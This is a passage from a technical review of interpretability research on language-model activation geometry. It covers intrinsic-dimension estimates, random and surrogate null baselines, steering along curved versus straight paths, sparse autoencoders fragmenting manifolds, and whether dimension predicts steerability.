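| Qwen 3.8 27B | 5,120 | 754 | 74 | 804 |

Deleting vectors at random raises the estimates slightly, as expected with a thinner sample. Deleting the short vectors sharply lowers the inflated estimates but doesn't change the estimate for Gemma 4, whose vectors all have the same length. Putting back a random quarter of the deleted vectors restores the full inflation, so a few hundred to a few thousand short vectors are enough to become neighbours of all the others. Rescaling all vectors to the same length works about as well as deleting the short ones, except in GLM-4.7, where hundreds of near-zero vectors point in the same direction and so form a new cluster once rescaled.

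After removing the short vectors, Quemy found that the ID of Pythia's embedding table was between 10 and 17 at every model size. This overturns Kataiwa and colleagues' finding that the ID rises with model size, from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Quemy had reproduced those numbers before making the correction. In the sparse code, short activations are also hubs, but they lower the estimate because their lengths, and therefore their distances, vary.

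Quemy also reran Robinson and colleagues' released test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. At small radii, the median dimension fell from 507 to 41 after the deletion, and the share of tokens above 300 fell from 82% to zero. The number of tokens for which the test rejected a manifold hardly changed, from 3 to 2. Quemy treats these few rejections as genuine and leaves them unexplained. If the test's threshold of 0.001 is uncorrected, about four rejections would be expected by chance, so these may need no explanation. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, but the procedure is simple enough for others to check quickly.

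### Vocabularies and random vectors

Two papers from 2026 appear to contradict each other about embedding tables. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* reports that the ID of the vocabulary is close to the ambient dimension in every model it covers, and takes this as a sign that the model has room to represent many concepts. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, report that the vocabulary's dimension is substantially lower than that of random vectors. They studied a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen, which the other paper also covers.

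One of the two papers compares its estimate with D and describes no random-vector baseline, while the other uses random vectors as its baseline. Nearest-neighbour estimators give random vectors a dimension well below D. Qwen 2.5 0.5B's embedding table has about 152,000 vectors of width 896. For the same number of random Gaussian vectors of that width, a rough calculation gives a TwoNN estimate of about 210. Quemy's TwoNN estimate for the real table is 16. This suggests that the vocabulary's dimension is far below that of random vectors, as Jaca and colleagues found, and that an estimate close to 896 would be higher than pure noise should give.

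They also use different estimators. Jaca and colleagues describe the correlation dimension, which counts the pairs of points closer than ε and estimates the dimension from how fast this count grows with ε. The other paper uses TLE, which also includes distances between a point's neighbours. It uses 20 neighbours per token and takes the ordinary average over all tokens. Averaging may account for part of the gap. In GPT-2, Quemy's 20-neighbour estimates have a median of 52 per token, but 22% of tokens are above 300. The ordinary average must therefore exceed 66, while the estimate for the whole table, which uses a harmonic mean and five neighbours, is 15. This doesn't explain a value of 768, and Quemy didn't test either paper, so the cause is still unknown. The obvious next step would be to run TLE on the same number of random vectors of the same width.

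Under the strict definition in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, a vocabulary has dimension zero. Neither estimate can therefore be compared with a useful true value, which makes the baseline more important.

A comparison must also apply the same standard to the null and the data. Guha calculates that random unit vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B allow only about 277 directions if the similarity of every pair has to stay below 0.0645. Because the model has 32,000 tokens, Guha infers that training has found a far better packing than chance would. But that limit is two standard deviations above the tokens' average similarity, so a few per cent of token pairs would normally exceed it, whereas no random pair was allowed to. Only about one random pair in 27,000 would exceed the limit, so by that measure random vectors do much better than the tokens.

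### Random networks and surrogate recordings in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have studied this problem for longer, because recordings of many neurons usually have far fewer effective dimensions than neurons. Some took this as a sign of specially organised wiring. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, asked how low the dimension would be with no organisation.

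In Zhao and colleagues' model, each neuron receives a weighted sum of all the others' firing rates plus a constant input representing the animal's situation. The weights and inputs are random with mean zero. If the weights are strong enough, the activity fluctuates chaotically. They calculated the PR of these fluctuations with a realistic limit on recording time, and the result agrees with the dimension measured in the motor cortex of monkeys.

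The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, as Zhao and colleagues explain. Activity in the cortex stays correlated with itself for about 100 milliseconds, and a reaching movement takes about a second, so one movement supplies roughly ten independent samples. By the finite-sample formula for PR, a true dimension of 50 would then give an estimate of about 8, and a true dimension of 1,000 an estimate of about 10. With estimates this close together, almost any model fits. If the data fail to reject a null, the null may be true, or there may be too few data to reject any null. The same caution applies to an ID computed from the successive tokens of one answer.

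They suggest statistics that would distinguish random from structured wiring more reliably. One is how the orientation of the activity cloud changes between situations. In their model, the orientation shifts much faster than the average activity does. A language-model version might compare the main directions of variance for two kinds of text, since even a null with no structure implies a definite amount of overlap between them.

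Elsayed and Cunningham's 2017 method builds the null from the recordings themselves. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains their concern that a large enough data set will contain almost any pattern by chance. The recordings form a three-way table of time points, neurons and experimental conditions. The method computes how activity covaries across each of the three, then generates surrogate recordings that are as random as possible while matching these covariances on average. A pattern counts as new only if it is stronger in the real recordings than in the surrogates.

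Researchers can choose which properties of the real data the surrogates keep. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses three types of surrogate, which match the data's covariance across time only, across time and neurons, or across time, neurons and conditions. Comparing a result across the three types shows which of these properties are enough to produce it.

*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* applied the method, with 1,000 repetitions, to the circles that motor-cortex activity traces during a reach. The circles were significant in the full population, but not when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had signals from muscles and joints. The underlying activity was the same, so the circles lost significance because there were fewer signals to test.

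In a language model, token positions could replace time, coordinates could replace neurons, and passages could replace conditions. Activations from the same passage or the same word resemble one another and end up as neighbours. The surrogates would keep some of that resemblance, which would make them a better null than independent Gaussian draws. They must not keep all of it, because a surrogate that preserved every inner product between activations would also preserve every distance, and every nearest-neighbour estimate would then match the real one.

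A last example measures usefulness instead of dimension. In *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, Kapitonova and Ball (2026) trained networks to move a simulated arm while aligning their internal states with recordings from monkeys' motor cortex. One of the six controls replaced the recordings with smooth random signals that had the same covariance eigenvalues, and another paired each reach with the recording of a different reach. Training with the real recordings produced significantly lower errors than all six controls on both trained and new targets. For one monkey and one type of network, the median squared error was 27 with the real recordings, 50 with the mismatched ones and 61 with none.

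So the recordings contain something useful beyond their spectrum. However, the random signals also have no connection to the individual reaches, and the spectrum is largely irrelevant because the alignment allows linear maps between the two sets of activity. Doing better than the random signals shows that the recordings carry information about the movements, and either a curved surface or a distributed code could carry it.

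## Evidence from probing and changing the activations

A model's activations can form a shape that the model doesn't use. GPT-2's weekday circle, for example, doesn't help it with weekday arithmetic. Dimension estimates and null comparisons can't show whether a model uses a shape because, unlike steering, they never run the rest of the model.

### The functional test

The full test compares two routes between the same two points:

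1. Choose a concept with ordered values, such as temperature, and write prompts that differ only in that value.
2. Average the activations for each value. These averages are the concept's centres.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the centres.
4. Move an activation along the curve from one centre to another, and run the remaining layers at several points on the way.
5. Do the same along the straight line between the two centres.
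6. Record the output that should change and also some outputs that should not.

If the later layers use the curve, moving the activation along it should shift the output smoothly through the intermediate values, and moving it in a straight line should produce outputs that fit no single value. If the values have separate directions, pushing the activation along one of them should change the output for that value and leave the others nearly unchanged. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a push of one unit along one direction typically changes the projection onto another by only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016.

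Take three weekdays and move from Monday to Wednesday. Score each day by the inner product between the activation and that day's own vector, scaled so that a day scores 1 at its own centre. Halfway along, the scores are:

| Geometry and route | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of seven days, along the circle | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Circle of seven days, straight across | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
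| Sharply winding curve, along the curve | about 0 | 1 | about 0 |
| Sharply winding curve, straight across | about 0.5 | about 0 | about 0.5 |
| Three perpendicular directions, straight across | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

On a plain circle, the straight route still favours Tuesday, but less strongly. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that Mistral's answer depends mainly on the angle. A sharply winding curve and three separate directions give the same scores on the straight route, so testing that route alone can't distinguish them. Only the winding curve has ordinary activations between Monday and Wednesday.

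The change to the activations also has to be large enough, because earlier work on GPT-2 found that small changes can have almost no effect on the output.

### Steering between neighbouring values

Bhalla and colleagues moved activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B along paths through the values of several concepts. For temperature, they used 150 prompts of the form "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". They kept enough principal components for 90% of the variance, grouped each concept's values into 5 to 10 bins, and placed 5 to 10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the centres of consecutive bins. At each point, they tracked the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning". They did the same for weekdays, colours, ages and years.

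The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the route, so the later layers respond to position along these sets of centres. But the route always went through the centres in order, which covers only half of the functional test. Going from Wednesday to Thursday is particularly uninformative because no weekday lies between them, so the probability should shift from one to the other under either reading. Going straight from Monday to Wednesday and checking whether Tuesday becomes more likely along the way would be more informative.

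The way the shift was applied also makes the result for temperature easier to interpret than the result for weekdays. The shift added each point's offset from the concept's average to the activation of a prompt near the middle of the range. For temperature, that activation is close to the average, so the sum lands near the intended point. Weekdays form a circle, and their average is at its centre, where no weekday's activation lies. By this description, adding Saturday's offset to a Thursday activation would give a point in the direction of Friday.

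Modell steered Llama 2 7B with a curve for release years, fitted to songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The fitting method searches for functions of the year that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can predict. It chooses the function f, the weights w and the constant b to minimise the average of

(f(z) − w·x − b)²,

where z is the year and x the activation, and f has mean 0 and variance 1. The method then finds the direction in activation space that goes with each function. These directions and functions together describe the curve. At layer 16, five such functions, after a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, roughly separate the decades. On titles that the fit had not used, the weighted sums explained 34 to 44% of the variance of each function.

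For the steering test, Modell took 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and asked the model for their release years. At the last token of each title, he added 100 times the curve's vector for a target year, repeating this for 70 target years at each of 32 layers. He then measured the probability that the model completed the prompt with a year within two years of the target. This probability was highest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade. It dropped sharply after layer 15 and returned to its normal level by layer 20, presumably because later positions had already received the date from the title.

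The model still completed the prompt with a valid year almost as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s. This is evidence that the push didn't break the output, but not that it preserved other facts about the work, such as its artist.

Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about curvature. First, Modell did not steer along a straight year direction for comparison, even though the activations also encode the year almost linearly. In every layer, the most predictable function was very close to the year itself. Second, the push was large. In the paper's definitions, the curve has the same units as the activations, so a multiplier of 100 shifts them a hundred times as far as the year normally does. Unless the code rescales the vectors, the result doesn't show how the model responds within its ordinary range.

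### A straight path that misses the target

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared both routes directly. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the probabilities the model assigned to the next number closely matched that distribution. The experimenters therefore have a known target, because an activation can encode any mean and spread, and they can tell which from the output.

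With σ fixed at 100 and μ running from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. Sarfati and colleagues then tried two routes for moving last-layer activations from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The straight route added half the difference between the centres for 700 and 300, and the curved route followed a smooth curve fitted through all the centres. Both routes moved the mean, but the straight route made the output distribution much too wide, while the curved route kept the spread close to 100.

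This is the clearest result in favour of a curve, but it isn't obvious why the straight route should fail. For a normal distribution, the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of a number n is

−(n − μ)² / 2σ² = μn/σ² − n²/2σ² − μ²/2σ².

The last term is the same for every n, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The other terms are linear in μ, so averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives the logits for a mean of 500 with the same spread. Only a rescaling and a weighted sum turn the last layer's activation into logits, and the rescaling would if anything make the distribution narrower here. If the model's outputs were exactly normal, the straight path would have produced the target distribution.

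The extra width must therefore come from the model's departures from a normal distribution, probably in the tails. The number 700 is four standard deviations from 300, so a normal distribution centered on 300 assigns it about 1/3,000 of the peak probability. If the model assigns it much more, the averaged logits are too flat between 300 and 700, and the distribution spreads out. In that case, the curve at the last layer matters for steering this model, but the task itself doesn't require the curve.

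The model also leaves the σ = 100 curve without any intervention. When the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through the list, the output's mean adapted quickly, but its spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. Activations that produce a wide output may therefore be normal when the mean is uncertain. If so, the straight route leaves the σ = 100 curve but stays on a larger surface where both mean and spread vary. Sarfati and colleagues show both routes in the space of output distributions but don't test whether the straight one passes through activations that the model reaches without intervention.

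Linear probes trained to identify the mean from nine options were right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at layer 15, compared with 11% for guessing. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 got steadily worse on pairs further along the curve, so each probe works only locally. Steering along the difference between two probes also widened the spread of the output. Steering along a smooth route built from all the probes kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

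### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The strongest evidence that a model computes with a curve comes from tracing a mechanism through several layers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths to work out whether the next word fits. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line on a low-dimensional curved manifold. Attention heads then "twist" this manifold to estimate how much room is left.

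To see why twisting is useful, suppose the model stores the character count c and the line width w as positions on two copies of the same circle. An attention head compares two vectors by applying a matrix to each and taking the inner product. If the matrix for the count rotates it forward by the angle of five characters, the inner product is cos(θ(c + 5) − θ(w)), which is largest when the line has exactly five characters left. A few heads with different rotations can then estimate the remaining space. If the model stored both numbers on straight lines, the inner product would be proportional to c × w, so it would grow with every character and never peak at a particular amount of remaining space.

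In the last step, the model represents its estimate of the remaining space and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions. In the plane of those directions, the cases where the word is too long to fit lie on one side of a straight line, so a weighted sum is enough to decide whether to break the line. The mechanism uses both geometries, with a curve for the comparison and separate directions for the decision.

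Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the account with interventions and also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, which they call visual illusions. Line breaking is an unusual task because the count is a single number with a definite correct value, so it's hard to know how many other concepts the model handles this way. Claude's weights are also not public, but T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* applied the same line-wrapping setup to open models. SAE directions there responded most strongly around one position in the line and less on either side. Automatically generated descriptions of these directions often missed their role in counting.

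### Why SAEs can fit a curve with many directions

Gurnee and colleagues found that families of sparse features divide up the counting manifold, so the same activations look like a list of separate features. Some of the interpretable SAE directions that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet could also be pieces of manifolds. SAE training encourages splitting up a curve because it penalises the total strength of the active directions.

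Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1, using N evenly spaced directions, with the two nearest ones active at a time. If neighbouring directions are an angle δ apart, the two strengths add up on average to tan(δ/2) / (δ/2). This gives:

| Directions | Angle between neighbours | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 |

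All three dictionaries can reconstruct the circle perfectly, so the reconstruction error is no lower with 24 directions than with four. The penalty is lower with 24, even though the circle has only one degree of freedom. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 directions on such a circle and also found that each direction fired on its own arc and that more directions gave a slightly lower loss.

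Michaud and colleagues got a different result when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. Extra directions then stopped helping early, and the SAEs did not divide up the circle. This is probably because a direction in this type of SAE turns on when a weighted sum passes a fixed threshold, so the width of the arc it picks out depends on the radius. GPT-2's weekday circle also varies in radius, so SAEs trained on real activations might not split every curve. The paper leaves this question open.

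Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the curve's subspace and fires at every point. In shattering, each direction covers its own section. In dilution, many overlapping directions fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve. They first tested SAEs on artificial data with a known structure. The data contained 48 small manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions, with four active in each data point. SAEs with 512 directions came closest to capture when about four directions were active at a time, and did worse with fewer or more.

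They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 65,536 directions, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they picked directions one at a time and measured how well the chosen directions reconstructed the concept's curve. The fit kept improving long after the number of directions exceeded the dimension of the curve's subspace. Current SAEs are therefore in the diluted regime, even when their overall reconstruction is good.

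Years form a helix in the model's activations. Most of the SAEs had some directions that responded to the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. The activations can therefore be described as one curve or as two features, digit and decade. Every combination of digit and decade is a year, and so a point on the helix. For example, changing only the digit of 1987 can give 1983. The two descriptions therefore make the same predictions for whole years, so this evidence does little to settle which is better.

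Individual directions also matched poorly between different SAEs trained on the same layer. The SAEs agreed strongly when Bhalla and colleagues compared them only on the points of one concept. The shape of the concept was therefore stable even though the individual directions depended on the SAE.

### Which directions fire together

Co-occurrence is a better clue than reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues fit a model from physics, the Ising model, to the on-off pattern of the SAE's directions. Let sᵢ be 1 if direction i is on and −1 if it is off. The model assigns each pattern a probability

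p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ),

where hᵢ accounts for how often direction i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how directly i and j affect each other once the rest are known. If a fixed group captures a curve, its couplings are positive. If the directions divide up a curve, their couplings are strongly negative, because a point in one section isn't in another. Diluted curves have a mixture of both, and features that vary separately should have couplings near zero.

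For weekdays, colours and temperature, grouping directions by their couplings correctly put each concept's three main directions together, but grouping them by similarity did not. Engels and colleagues used similarity to find their circles, so their search may have missed many curves. Applied to a whole dictionary, the couplings recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. They also revealed a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text.

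A nonzero coupling can occur without a curve. French and German rarely occur in the same sentence, so their directions would have a negative coupling even if the two languages were separate features. Directions for topics that often appear together would have a positive coupling. Couplings can therefore identify candidate curves, which researchers then need to test by steering.

### Does intrinsic dimension predict steering?

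If the dimension of a set of activations were a good guide to how the model uses them, it might predict how well steering works. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 38 data sets on personality traits, truthfulness and safety. For each data set and layer, they computed the average difference between activations for a desired answer and for its opposite, then added multiples of this vector to the activation. They defined steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's preference for the desired answer as the multiple increased.

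They compared steerability with four properties of the activations. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Alignment is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences it averages. Manifold capacity measures how few random dimensions are enough to separate the groups, and the ID is the TwoNN estimate for the set of differences. The table gives the correlations with steerability:

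| Property | Range across the six models | All models, controlling for data set | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Intrinsic dimension was the weakest predictor. Its correlation was negative for personality traits and positive for truthfulness and safety, and it nearly vanished after controlling for layer.

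They repeated the comparison on artificial activations built as a distributed code, with 512 to 5,120 coordinates, up to 100 times as many directions as coordinates, and 20 to 120 directions active at once. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector aligned with the true feature (rank correlation 0.91) and had almost no relation to how much the directions overlapped. The ID tended to rise with the number of active features, as one would expect for a distributed code, but the correlation was modest (0.37). Within any one configuration, the ID had no relation to how well the vector recovered the feature.

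In these results, steering works well where the two groups are well separated. The results don't favour either interpretation of high dimension, because the design can't detect a curve. The ID describes differences between paired activations, not the activations themselves. All the steering is along straight lines, and the slope of a fitted line averages over any bend in the response. Bhattarai and Alhanai also didn't test whether steering changed anything else in the model's output, which is where the effect of leaving a curve would most likely show.

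### Curves for one concept and the shape of the whole cloud

Most of these experiments concern a single concept, and the claim that one concept's activations lie on a curve is much weaker than the claim that all activations lie on a manifold. The curve's low dimension comes from the prompts. If every prompt reads "They are 40 years old" with only the number changed, the activations depend only on that number, so they trace a curve if they vary smoothly with it. The experiments show that the curve is smooth, how it bends and whether the model's output follows it.

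One-parameter curves in the activations are compatible with every interpretation of high effective dimension. A single surface with 20 coordinates contains a curve for each coordinate, and a sum of small manifolds has one curve per concept. Even a pure distributed code gives a one-parameter path when the strength of a single feature varies, although that path is straight. Bent curves are evidence against the claim that all features are straight lines, and the most direct evidence of this kind comes from the steering results of Sarfati and colleagues and the counting mechanism in Claude. Neither result shows that all the activations lie on one low-dimensional surface.

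Some of the findings bear on the whole cloud because they involve more than one concept or many contexts. Modell's vectors for release years, fitted to one set of works, shifted the model's answers for other songs, films and books. This is expected if the year contributes to the activation in the same way whatever else the activation contains, though the large multiplier applied to the vectors weakens the evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found remaining space and word length on perpendicular directions, which also fits a sum of separate contributions.

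Sarfati and colleagues tested additivity by adding the shift in activation when only the mean changes to the shift when only the spread changes, and using the sum to predict the activation when both change. The predictions clearly missed the true centres. However, mean and spread describe a single belief about the next number, so they may share a two-dimensional surface that doesn't split into two curves. This result therefore doesn't show whether the shifts for unrelated concepts, such as a weekday and a temperature, add up.

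A simple count also makes a single low-dimensional surface less plausible. Bhalla and colleagues examined nine concepts at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B: colour, temperature, age, place, weekday, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. If colour and place each need two coordinates and the others one, the nine need about eleven in total. Estimates of the ID for whole clouds of activations are often around 20, and a language model surely represents far more than twice as many concepts. If the estimates are roughly right, only a few of these concepts can vary at any one point. A single surface with 20 coordinates could represent them all only if the same coordinate stood for different concepts in different regions, such as temperature in one and age in another.
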